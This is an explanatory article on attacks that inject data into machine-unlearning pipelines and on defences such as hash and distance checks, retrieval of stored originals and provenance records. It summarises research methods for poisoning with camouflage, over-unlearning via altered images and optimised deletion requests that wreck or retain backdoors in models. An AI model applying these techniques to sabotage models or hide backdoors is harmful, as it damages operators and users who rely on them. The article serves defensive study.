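# Data injection attacks on machine unlearning and how to detect and trace them

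## What an unlearning pipeline does and where harmful data can enter

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. During training, each item of data shifts many of the model's numerical parameters, and deleting the original file does not reverse those shifts. Cao and Yang introduced the concept in 2015, according to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024). Their method suited models that learn from a small number of sums over the training data, because forgetting an item then only requires updating those sums. Neural networks do not learn that way, and most later work is on other ways to undo or contain an item's influence.

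The operator, the organisation that holds the model and carries out deletions, trains on data from contributors, who may later send it deletion requests. In a data injection attack, an attacker adds or alters data through one of these two channels. The attacker tries to make the model lose something nobody asked to have removed, to make it keep something the operator meant to remove, or to make deletion require so much computation that the operator cannot keep up.

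### Why operators delete data from models

In Europe, the legal motive for unlearning comes from Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. A person can require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" if the data are no longer necessary for their purpose, the person withdraws consent or objects to the processing, the processing was unlawful, another law requires erasure, or an online service collected the data from a child. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, public health, scientific research and the defence of legal claims.

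Article 17 does not mention trained models. CNIL, the French data protection authority, takes the view in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that the right covers training datasets and any model that still contains extractable personal data, but it lets operators weigh the cost. A public figure who asks to be removed from a large language model can in principle expect a refusal because retraining is so expensive, but a claimant whose insurance settlement appears in a model's answers can expect the operator to propose a remedy. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this position with that of Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee and that Article 17 therefore supports a request for it. How much unlearning operators will have to do depends largely on which reading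 prevails.

Copyright is another motive for unlearning. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. According to an undated law-firm note, *Machine Unlearning – A Potential Option for Remedy?*, unlearning has not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions.

Operators also use unlearning for safety. They may want a model to lose actionable knowledge of biological agents, chemical synthesis or cyberattacks, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) lists among the main targets of unlearning. Or they may have discovered poisoning, where someone added or altered training data to make the model misbehave. Poisoning often creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and then does what the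 attacker wanted. Unlearning the poisoned items seems like the natural repair, so attackers who inject data may target the same procedure that operators use to defend against it.

### The goal, stated formally

Let $D$ be the training set and $A$ the training algorithm, so that $A(D)$ is the trained model. The forget set $D_f$ holds the data to remove, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ holds everything else. An unlearning procedure $U$ should satisfy

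$$U\big(A(D),\, D,\, D_f\big) \;\approx\; A(D_r).$$

The left side is the model after unlearning, and the right side is the model the operator would have obtained by training without the forget set from the start.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the strict definition of unlearning. Because training starts from random parameters and draws data in random batches, the same data can produce many different models. Under this definition, unlearning therefore succeeds when it produces the same probability distribution over models as training without the deleted data would. Inspecting one model's parameters cannot show whether this holds, because different data can also produce the same parameters. In practice, deletion requests arrive one after another, so *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the goal to require that, after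 each request, the operator publish a result that matches a fresh training run on the remaining data.

Two features of this definition matter for security. First, it compares the unlearned model with one trained on the retain set $D_r$, so if $D_r$ contains poison, a procedure that meets the definition perfectly still produces a poisoned model. Second, it assumes that the forget set was part of the training data $D$. When a request contains a record that was never in $D$, removing it from $D$ changes nothing, so the procedure should leave the model unchanged. Retraining does this automatically, but methods that act directly on the content of the forget set do not, which makes many of the attacks on deletion requests possible.

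### Exact unlearning

The plainest exact method discards the model and trains again on the retain set:

$$\theta_u = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in D_r} \ell(z;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\ell$ for the training loss, a measure of the model's error on an item $z$. Nothing of the forget set can survive, but the operator pays for a whole training run.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced that price with a scheme called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The operator divides the data into $S$ separate shards and trains one model on each, so that every item influences exactly one model. For a prediction it combines the answers of all $S$ models, for instance by majority vote. After a deletion the ensemble is

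$$F(x) = \mathrm{agg}\big(F_1(x), \dots, F_S(x)\big), \qquad F_k = A(D_k \setminus D_f),$$

and only the models whose shards $D_k$ contained deleted items need new training. Slicing saves more time. Each model learns its shard in successive slices, and the operator stores the parameters before every new slice, so retraining can resume from the last stored state that predates the deleted item. The cost is storage, and sometimes accuracy, because each model sees less data.

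With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-classification task, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's top five guesses, fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on related data reduced that drop to about two points.

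The saving also depends on how many requests arrive. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding helps only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. If $K$ requests fall at random over $S$ shards and the operator processes them together, the expected share of shards that need retraining is $1-(1-1/S)^K$, which is 95% for 20 shards and 60 requests. Someone who knew which shard held each record could force all 20 shards to retrain with only 20 requests, and could choose records from the earliest slices so that each model had to retrain from the beginning.

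Deletion requests do not arrive at random. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a guild of romance authors whose members withdraw their novels together, and also describes people who request deletion because of how the model behaves after other people's deletions. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee of exact unlearning holds when requesters do not adapt to the published models, but can fail when they do. The paper's proposed remedy includes drawing the shards independently of one another.

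### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods keep the existing model and adjust it. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model assigns to the training text, and gradient ascent reverses the direction for the forget set. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, the operator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

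where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to output $y$ after input $x$. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the objective contains no natural stopping point. If the operator pushes too long or too hard, the model loses its general abilities along with the target.

The usual correction adds a term for the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_r(\theta).$$

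The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the operator protects the remaining knowledge. For $\mathcal{L}_r$, some operators use the ordinary training loss on retained data. Others use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the output probability distributions of the new and original models differ on that data. Both options protect only the knowledge covered by the retained examples that the operator includes.

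A different family calculates how the parameters would have moved without the forget set. At the end of successful training the gradients over all of $D$ sum to zero, which means that the retain set and the forget set pull on the parameters with equal and opposite force. One Newton step towards the optimum of the retain set is therefore

$$\theta_u = \theta^{*} + H_r^{-1} \sum_{z \in D_f} \nabla \ell(z;\theta^{*}),$$

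where $\theta^{*}$ denotes the trained parameters and $H_r$ the matrix of second derivatives of the retain-set loss. Methods based on influence functions, which estimate what each training item contributed to the parameters, rest on the same calculation. For a quadratic loss with a single minimum, the step lands exactly on the retrained model. Neural networks have no such loss, and the matrix is very expensive to compute for a large one. Most of the theory concerns models with few parameters and convex losses, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), which describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods as poorly understood.

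In a review of work up to mid-2026, Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the families of methods they examined achieves the formal goal of unlearning on large language models, which is equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. They describe gradient ascent as a new course of training that leaves much of the underlying representation intact, rather than a reversal of the original training.

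### One deletion request, from receipt to release

Suppose a contributor asks an operator to remove her posts from a language model. Under the GDPR, the operator has one month to answer, which it may extend by two months for complex or numerous requests. CNIL advises operators to tell requesters whether they interpret the request as covering the training data, the model or both.

The operator next checks the requester's identity, though less strictly than a security engineer might want. According to the same guidance, it may demand proof that the data belong to the requester only if it has reasonable doubts. The law protects people who want to exercise a right, and heavy checks would deter them.

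Then the operator has to match the person to the data. Training sets often contain no names, and the law does not require operators to keep identifying details in case someone makes a request. The requester may help by supplying a username, a web address, an image, a recording, or prompts that she believes make the model output her data. Finding a record in the training set does not prove that the model memorised it. Grasshoff and colleagues stress that any assessment of what a model contains has to be based on the model itself, and that there is not yet a reliable way to do this for one individual.

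When a requester submits a file to be forgotten, the operator can use it to find the matching record in its own archive and put that record in the forget set, or it can put the submitted file in the forget set directly. The second option lets the requester write part of the input to the unlearning algorithm.

The operator then selects a method and runs it. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that the choice depends on the type of data and model and on whether thoroughness or speed matters more. An operator that retrains periodically can handle many requests in one run and use output filters in the meantime, though a filter only stops the system from showing the data and does not remove it from the model.

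Before release, the operator tests whether the forget set has lost its influence and whether performance on everything else has been preserved. Good results on standard tests are only limited evidence that the model has forgotten. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten information by varying the questions and using strategic prompts. The highest recovery rate was 84.3% of tests, according to *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

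When operators release a new version of a model after unlearning, CNIL recommends that they supply it to users and encourage them to delete the old one. Other companies may already have built products on the earlier model. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark" because neither the operator nor the contributor can easily trace them. Deleting data from the original model does not change these derivatives.

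### Where an attacker can add data, and to what end

An attacker can contribute harmful data before training. This may be ordinary poison, or poison accompanied by camouflage data that cancels its effect, so that the newly trained model passes inspection. Contributors commonly have the right to withdraw their data, so one attacker can supply both the poison and the camouflage, then request deletion of the camouflage to restore the poison's effect.

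The deletion request is the next point where an attacker can interfere. If the operator accepts submitted files as the forget set, an attacker can submit altered or invented records without having contributed any training data. An attacker who did contribute data can instead request the deletion of genuine records, chosen for the damage their removal causes. Checking that each record was in the training set blocks invented records but doesn't prevent this second attack.

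Harmful data can enter through messages exchanged during unlearning only when the operator works with other parties. In federated learning, for example, many clients keep their own data and send parameter updates to a central server. To unlearn, the server may need new updates from the remaining clients, and a hostile client can alter what it sends.

Attackers can also compare a model before and after a deletion to work out what was deleted. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reviews many of these attacks. Because these attacks extract information and inject nothing, they pose a separate privacy problem.

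Depending on the attacker's goal, a model that forgets the wrong thing may become less accurate in general or fail only on inputs the attacker selected, such as pictures of one person. Operators may find this hard to distinguish from the damage that approximate unlearning causes even when every request is legitimate. Grasshoff and colleagues cite findings that performance can deteriorate exponentially as deletions accumulate.

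If the model fails to forget what it should, the operator releases it believing that a backdoor or dangerous skill is gone when it is still there. Shankar and colleagues consider planted associations the category most resistant to gradient-based unlearning. Partially removing a backdoor helps little, since the attacker knows the exact trigger and needs only that one input to work.

Some attacks increase the computation that unlearning requires without changing the model's behaviour. They exploit the gap between the small update an operator hopes to make and the full retraining that is sometimes necessary. SISA has this gap, as the shard arithmetic shows. Certified removal systems have it too, because they switch from approximate updates to full retraining under set conditions. Liu and colleagues describe poisoned data designed to trigger that switch sooner.

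An attacker's capabilities also depend on their access to the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and calculate which data would do the most damage, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and study the answers. Liu and colleagues also describe a grey-box attacker, who has partial knowledge, such as the architecture or some of the training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to that version of it. Shankar and colleagues observe that most published evaluations of language-model unlearning assume black-box attackers, and judge that this understates the threat in most real deployments. Attackers who inject data also know exactly what they planted, even if their access to the model is restricted.

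### How far operators use unlearning in 2026

Most operators do not appear to unlearn in the technical sense when an individual asks for erasure. Divija Kota, a product manager at Microsoft who writes for a privacy professionals' association, reports in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that privacy teams delete the source data wherever they store it, exclude the person from future training runs, and leave existing models as they are. This is one practitioner's description, not a survey. Kota defends the practice because an operator can guarantee and audit exclusion today, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough. The defence applies only if the training was lawful, the request concerns one person, and evaluation shows that the model does not leak the data. No enforcement case has tested it.

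Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) describes existing methods as not yet suitable for routine use in large production systems. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* says individuals "may one day" be able to have their data deleted from a deployed model's weights on request. Contributors may not see the difference between excluding data from future training and unlearning it. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), the music-policy writer Chris Castle warns musicians that a promise to remove works from future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them.

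Organisations are inconsistent even in how they delete ordinary records. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on answers that 32 European data protection authorities gathered from 764 organisations. Seventeen authorities raised concerns about missing or incomplete procedures for erasure requests, and half of those responding had concerns about back-ups. About 70% of the organisations received fewer than ten requests a year. At that volume, a burst of coordinated requests should be easy to notice, but more than half of the organisations were public bodies, and a consumer service with millions of users may receive far more requests.

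Excluding records from the next training run prevents only some attacks. An invented record cannot distort a model through gradient ascent if the operator never runs gradient ascent. But an attacker can still expose poison hidden by camouflage records. Once the operator deletes the camouflage on request, the next training run uses the poison without the data that masked its effect, just as it would under exact unlearning.

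The known attacks on unlearning are mostly demonstrations by researchers, and those that Liu and colleagues describe come from research papers. Shankar and colleagues cite real-world incidents in which chatbots repeated private information or invented legal citations, but neither kind involves an attack on unlearning. Neither survey is a register of security incidents, and operators have little reason to publicise them, so it is unknown whether anyone has tried such an attack on a working service.

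## Checking that the data to be deleted was ever in the training set

The formal goal of unlearning assumes that the forget set is part of the training set, or $D_f \subset D$. This normally holds in experiments, because researchers draw the forget set from the training data. An operator that accepts files from requesters cannot be sure it holds, because someone may submit a photograph that was never in the training set, or an altered copy of one that was.

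If an operator unlearns by retraining, a false request wastes at most one training run, but with an approximate method it can damage the model. The rest of the training data balances a genuine item's influence on the parameters, and unlearning removes that influence. An item that was never in the training set had no influence, so a method that "removes" it is in effect training the model on that item with a negative weight.

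### A worked example with two weights

A small constructed case shows the difference. Take a linear classifier with weights $w = (1,1)$, which gives an input $x$ the label $+1$ if $w \cdot x$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. Its training data included the examples $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with label $+1$. The logistic loss on an example with label $y$ is $\ell = \log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, and one step of gradient ascent with step size 1 gives

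$$w' = w + \nabla \ell = w - \sigma(-y\,w\cdot x)\; y\,x, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\,w\cdot x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so it measures the model's error on the example.

Suppose the contributor of $(1,0)$ asks for its deletion. The model scores this example at 1, its error is 0.269, and the new weights are $(0.731, 1)$. The retained example $(0,1)$ keeps its score of 1, so the model still classifies it correctly.

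Now suppose an attacker submits $(-3,2)$ with label $+1$, which was never in the training set. Its score is $-1$, so the model misclassifies it, with an error of 0.731. The new weights are $(1,1) - 0.731\,(-3,2) = (3.193, -0.462)$. The retained example $(0,1)$ now scores $-0.462$, so the model misclassifies it too.

The second step is almost ten times as long as the first. A factor of 3.6 comes from the size of the input, which an operator can limit by rejecting values outside the normal range. The remaining factor of 2.7 comes from the model's error, which is harder to limit. Training lowers the error on the training data, so a genuine record usually has a small gradient when its deletion request arrives. The attacker's record was not in the training data, so its gradient can be large.

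A long step is not always harmful. If the attacker had submitted $(-3,0)$ instead, the weights would have moved even further, to $(3.858, 1)$, but $(0,1)$ would have kept its correct label. To do damage, the attacker has to find a record whose gradient points in a direction that predictions on the retained data depend on. The published attacks differ mainly in how they find such a record.

### Over-unlearning by altered images

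In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a cloud service that hosts a model for the company that trained it. The service answers queries and carries out deletions but holds none of the training data, either because contributors do not want it stored there or because data protection rules make storage a burden. A contributor who wants to withdraw therefore uploads the images to be forgotten. The attacker is a real contributor with black-box access, who sees only the probabilities the model returns.

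The attacker's aim is what Hu and colleagues call over-unlearning. Let $\alpha_1$ be the model's accuracy on a class of images after the service has unlearned the contributor's original images, and $\alpha_2$ its accuracy after the service has unlearned altered versions of them by the same method. Over-unlearning has occurred if $\alpha_2 < \alpha_1$. The baseline is $\alpha_1$ rather than the model's accuracy before unlearning, because unlearning the original images also lowers accuracy somewhat. In their example, a classifier recognises 90% of dogs before unlearning and 88% after unlearning the original images, so 80% after unlearning altered images would be over-unlearning.

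The simpler of the two techniques is blending, in which the attacker overlays each image with a faint picture from another class so that the service unlearns some of that class as well. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, blending 2,000 airplane images equally with cat pictures lowered accuracy on cats by 8.1 percentage points more than honest unlearning did. Blending had no measurable effect on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

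The other technique, pushing, works better. A classifier divides possible images into regions, one for each class, and is less certain about images near a boundary. The attacker repeatedly queries the model and uses its outputs to make small changes to an image's pixels until the image lies just inside the boundary of its region or just across it. Human inspectors cannot easily see the changes. When the service unlearned 400 airplane images altered this way, a tenth of the class, accuracy on airplanes fell to about 29.5%, compared with 81.7% after an honest deletion. With 2,000 images, it fell to about 2%.

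Attackers could also influence which wrong label the model gave. Hu and colleagues pushed 2,000 airplane images towards the region for cats. After unlearning, the model labelled as cats 378 of the 878 airplanes it had previously classified correctly, compared with five after an honest request to delete the same number of images.

An operator who watches only overall accuracy could miss such damage. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so each contributes only one per cent to the total. After unlearning 200 pushed apple images, overall accuracy was about 49%, within a point of the result of honest unlearning. In one run, where the attacker pushed the apples towards sweet peppers, the model went from recognising 71 apple pictures to recognising two, compared with 54 after an honest deletion.

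The most severe of these results require a large deletion request. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) object in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* that a request to delete 2,000 images, half of the training data for one class, may well alert the operator. The effect also varied with the model. With 400 images, pushing reduced overall accuracy by 5.7 points on the network that Hu and colleagues used for most of their tests, but by at most 2.5 points on a network with a different design.

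### Optimising a request through the unlearning step

Hu and colleagues' attacker relies on a rule of thumb, that images near a boundary will do more damage. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, replaced the rule of thumb with a calculation. Their attacker starts from a few genuine training images, keeps the labels, and adjusts the pixels $X$ so as to increase

$$g(X) = \mathcal{L}_r\Big(U\big(\theta^{*}, (X, y), D_r\big)\Big).$$

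Here $U$ is the operator's unlearning method, $\theta^{*}$ is the current model, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the error on the retained data. $g$ is therefore the model's error on the retained data after the operator grants the deletion request.

Gradient-ascent unlearning is a short series of differentiable steps, so a white-box attacker can simulate it, measure the resulting error, and calculate how each pixel of the submitted images contributed to that error. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly to raise the error and repeats the simulation, typically hundreds or thousands of times. On CIFAR-10, an attack with 1,000 repetitions took about 72 seconds on one graphics processor, and on ImageNet it took between 13 and 29 minutes.

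Huang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier from a public unlearning competition and a standard ImageNet classifier, with forget sets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 images. The operator used gradient ascent, either alone or with one of its two usual corrections, which are the ordinary loss on retained data and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

Honest requests did little harm, leaving the CIFAR-10 model correct on 87% to 88% of test images and about 98% or more of the retained training images. After the white-box attack, test accuracy was 0.4% on ImageNet and 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. Both attack results come from the most successful settings in a search over the attack's step size and length, a search that a white-box attacker could also run.

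Neither correction helped. With them in place, the largest falls in accuracy on retained data were still between 89 and 97 points, depending on the dataset and the number of images. This is partly because Huang and colleagues ran each unlearning procedure for one pass over the forget set in batches of 128, so for 100 images or fewer the whole procedure is a single update. At the start of that update the model is still identical to the original, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero and has no gradient. The ordinary retained loss is also nearly flat, because the model already fits the retained data. Both terms can correct damage only in later steps, which a single update doesn't have. The result is clear evidence of the risk in short unlearning runs, but weaker evidence about an operator that takes many small steps and checks the retained data along the way.

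For the same reason, the attacker unsurprisingly hardly needs to know which of the three methods the operator uses. When Huang and colleagues optimised 20 images against one method and submitted them to another, accuracy on retained data still fell by more than 91 points in the worst case.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters more. To simulate an attacker without access to it, the images were optimised against a substitute trained on CIFAR-10 and then submitted to the competition model. Ten images reduced accuracy on retained data by 48 points on average and by 68 at most. The average loss was 29 points with 20 images, 12 with 50 and under four with 100. Attacks with small forget sets transfer better between models, so an operator can't judge the danger of a request by its size.

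In a targeted version, the attacker raises the error on a single class. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy fell sharply on the chosen CIFAR-10 classes and by less than ten points on the others. This may be the more worrying result, because a fault in one class is easier to overlook. Any operator that tests a model before release will notice an overall accuracy of 3.6% and can go back to the previous version, although it still has to work out which request in a batch caused the failure.

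A black-box attack estimates the effect of each change by trial. The attacker adds a small random pattern to the images, then subtracts it, and compares the two resulting values of $g$. On ImageNet the attack reduced test accuracy to 1.3%, but the outcome varied greatly between forget sets. With 50 images, accuracy on retained data fell by an average of 56 points, with a standard deviation of 46, which suggests that some sets ruined the model and others barely affected it.

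The preprint reports incompatible results for CIFAR-10. In its results table, accuracy falls by at most 42 points on retained data and 38 points on test images, which would leave test accuracy at about 50%. But the text reports a fall of 89.6 points, and the abstract reports a test accuracy of 8.5%, as does the abstract of the conference version by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025). Even the smaller fall would make the classifier useless for most purposes.

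A more basic problem is that the "black-box" attack still needs the operator's cooperation. Each value of $g$ is the error after a trial deletion, so an attack with 1,000 steps requires at least 2,000 trial deletions. No operator is likely to run these for a stranger and report each result. The experiments with a substitute model are probably a better guide to what an outsider could achieve.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence concerns image classifiers and methods based on gradient ascent. They also consider the present risk low because few operators have deployed unlearning.

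### Comparing the submitted file with a stored record

An obvious defence is to refuse any file that was not in the training set. The strictest form uses a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. The operator records the hash of every item before training, then hashes each file submitted for deletion and looks for a match. Ma and colleagues point out that this stops both kinds of attack described so far, since the attacker's images are no longer the ones in the training set.

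Hu and colleagues give two reasons why an operator might not want to rely on an exact hash check. First, a table of hashes reveals who contributed, because anyone who has both the table and a photograph can check whether the photograph was in the training set. This matters when the model was trained on, for example, the records of one clinic's patients. Second, honest people often no longer have the exact file, because a phone, messaging service or website may have converted or recompressed it. The check then fails, and the operator may be fined under the GDPR for refusing a valid request.

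An operator that has stored nothing can instead use membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs whether a given item was in its training data. Hu and colleagues consider that it takes too much computation and is too inaccurate for this purpose, and note that it works poorly on models that generalise well, which are the ones operators try to build.

An operator that wants to serve honest requesters needs a check with some tolerance. The check measures how far the submitted file is from the stored record and accepts the file if the distance is below a threshold. Huang and colleagues tested six such distance measures.

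Four of the measures are image hashes designed to change little when the picture changes little. Average hashing shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and records which cells are brighter than the average. Difference hashing records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour. Perceptual and wavelet hashing break the picture down into broad and fine patterns and keep a summary of the broad ones. The fifth measure, LPIPS, passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses, which tends to agree with human judgements of similarity. The operator can store the hashes or the network's responses without keeping the pictures. The sixth measure is the distance between pixel values, and the operator needs the original images to calculate it.

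For honest requests, Huang and colleagues resaved 100 CIFAR-10 images as JPEG files at quality 20, 50 and 80, where a lower number means heavier compression. Common software uses settings of around 70 to 80. For hostile requests, they used two versions of their attack. The plain version let the attacker change the pixels without limit and reduced accuracy on retained data by 92.8 points. The stealthy version capped the total size of the change and still reduced accuracy by 84.1 points.

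The table gives each measure's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hostile image lies further from its stored record than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Plain attack, JPEG quality 20 / 50 / 80 | Stealthy attack, JPEG quality 20 / 50 / 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | 0.84 / 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.29 / 0.40 |
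| Perceptual hashing | 0.94 / 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.13 / 0.29 / 0.43 |
| Difference hashing | 0.92 / 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.07 / 0.21 / 0.31 |
| Wavelet hashing | 0.80 / 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.18 / 0.28 / 0.37 |
| LPIPS | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Pixel distance | 0.87 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |

Every measure works reasonably well against the plain attack, and LPIPS is almost perfect, but all of them do worse than chance against the stealthy attack. LPIPS and pixel distance both have an AUC of 0.00 on the stealthy attack, so practically every attack image was closer to the original than every legitimate copy. Any threshold that accepted the legitimate copies would also have accepted the attack images.

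An operator could reverse the rule and refuse files that are suspiciously close to a stored record without being identical. This would have worked on the images in the experiment, but the attacker decides how large the changes are. Files from the plain attack are further from the stored records than honest copies are, and files from the stealthy attack are nearer, so an attacker who knew the rule could aim for a distance in between.

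The underlying trouble is that these measures record how much a picture has changed and ignore in which direction. Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about a deliberately simple model that makes this precise. Training adds up the $n$ training records, each multiplied by its label, to give $h = \sum_i y_i x_i$. Unlearning subtracts the forget set from that sum, which is exactly right for genuine records. Each record has a length of about 1, and the space has so many dimensions that any two records are almost perpendicular. The attacker takes $m$ genuine records and moves each of them a distance $\varepsilon$, towards $h$ if its label is $+1$ and away from $h$ if its label is $-1$. When the operator subtracts the altered records, it also subtracts $m$ small pieces of $h$ itself. For a retained record, the score multiplied by the correct label becomes roughly

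$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon\, m}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and a negative value means a wrong answer. Once $m$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$, the model misclassifies every retained record.

With 10,000 training records and changes a tenth as long as the records, this takes a little over 1,000 altered records. If 1,000 honest requesters submitted copies with random noise of the same length, the model would barely change, because the noise would point in a different direction each time and have almost no component along $h$. A distance check cannot distinguish the two groups because their changes are equally long.

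Neural networks were much more fragile than this model, since ten images were enough for the attack to work. Huang and colleagues suspect that in a neural network a small change to the pixels can cause a much larger change in the gradient. They also note that their operator averaged the gradient over the forget set, so the attack cannot have depended on the number of images alone, whereas in the linear case it does.

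Even a much better check would still refuse mostly honest requests, because hostile ones are presumably rare. In a hypothetical example, an operator receives 10,000 deletion requests, of which 20 are hostile, and its check catches 80% of the hostile requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. None of the six measures came close to that performance against the stealthy attack. The check would catch 16 attacks and miss four, but it would also refuse 499 of the 9,980 honest requests. Only about 3% of the 515 refused requests would be hostile.

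If refusal is final, 499 people lose a legal right because of how their phones saved a picture. If refusal leads to manual review, the operator has 515 cases to examine, and reviewers cannot decide them by looking at the images. They would need other evidence, such as records of who contributed what or a commitment to the contents of the training set. Four hostile requests also passed the check, and in the white-box experiments one request for ten images was enough to ruin a model. Stricter thresholds would let fewer hostile requests through but wrongly refuse more legitimate ones.

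Most organisations in the European survey of erasure practice receive so few requests that staff could investigate each one. The balance between rejecting valid requests and accepting false ones matters most for large consumer services, which are also the most likely to automate their decisions.

### Using the stored original instead of the submitted file

An operator that has kept its training data can avoid most of this difficulty. Huang and colleagues propose that the operator search its stored training images for the closest match to the submitted image and put that match in the forget set. A stealthy alteration then achieves nothing, because the unlearning algorithm receives the unaltered original instead of the attacker's image. An honest requester with a compressed copy still gets the right record deleted. Ma and colleagues mention an even simpler arrangement, in which requesters identify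 a record by its index number and submit no content.

The operator still needs a distance threshold. A search for the closest match always returns something, even if the requester's picture was never in the training set, so without a threshold a stranger could have other people's records deleted by submitting similar pictures. The operator can set the threshold more loosely than before, because a mistake now removes one genuine record from the model's training data instead of exposing the model to an optimised one. Checking that the requester contributed the matched record would reduce such mistakes further.

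To retrieve the original training data for a deletion request, the operator has to keep that data. Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out that the risks of stored data, such as breaches, grow over time. Those risks also apply to an archive kept to handle deletion requests safely. The cloud service that Hu and colleagues describe has no training data to search, so it can't retrieve the original unless the company that trained the model takes part in each deletion. A table of hashes takes less storage and reveals less than the images, but the operator can use it only to accept or refuse a file, not to recover the original.

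Someone who asks for a language model to unlearn something often wants it to forget a subject rather than a particular file, so there may be no single original to retrieve. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) says that research usually assumes the requester must supply the forget set. It proposes that the requester supply only a minimal pointer to the target and that the provider construct the forget set. This text need not come from the training data, so the condition $D_f \subset D$ may still fail, but a potential attacker no longer chooses the wording.

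Retrieval guarantees that every record in the forget set is genuine, but the requester still chooses which records to delete. Huang and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by drawing 3,000 random forget sets of each size from the CIFAR-10 training data and unlearning each by gradient ascent. With ten images, the model's error on retained data was 3.8% on average and 30.9% for the worst set. The gap narrowed as the sets grew. The average and worst errors were 1.3% and 9.5% for sets of 20 images, and 0.6% and 1.1% for sets of 100.

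The 30.9% figure is the worst of 3,000 random draws, so an attacker who searched systematically might find a more harmful set. But the attacker would have to be entitled to delete all ten images, and few contributors have the whole training set to choose from. Retraining does not remove the effect entirely. In a similar test of exact unlearning, with 500 draws per size, the choice of images still had some effect on the error on retained data, and larger forget sets were slightly more harmful in that test. Ma and colleagues go further by considering an attacker who prepares the data before contributing it, so that every record in the later deletion request was in the training set and passes an exact hash check.

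## Keeping records of who supplied which data and what was deleted

An operator needs an orderly record of its training data to work from stored originals or let requesters cite an index number. It has to start that record before training, because it will struggle to work out later which of several similar files it used in which run.

### What to record for each item

The record for one photograph in an invented dataset might look like this.

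| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48213 | Lets a requester name the item without uploading it |
| Content hash | Hash of the file used in training | Finds identical copies and reveals later changes |
| Supplier and person concerned | Account 7105; the woman in the picture | Settles who may ask for deletion |
| Time received | 3 March 2026 | Shows which of two copies arrived first |
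| Training runs | Runs 12 and 14; shard 6, slice 2 | Lists the models that need correcting |
| Copies and near-copies | Identical to 51002; close to 39977 | Shows what would remain after a deletion |
| Deletion status | Requested 9 November; run 15 trained without it | Tracks open requests and prevents re-use |

The person who supplies data may not be the person the data is about. If a man uploads a picture of his neighbour, she can ask for its erasure under the GDPR even though she didn't supply it, while his own claim probably depends on his contract with the operator. The operator should hash the file both as it arrived and after any cropping or resizing, since the model trains on the processed version. When the operator deletes the photograph, it has a reason to keep the hashes, because they can help it detect if a later web crawl collects the same file again.

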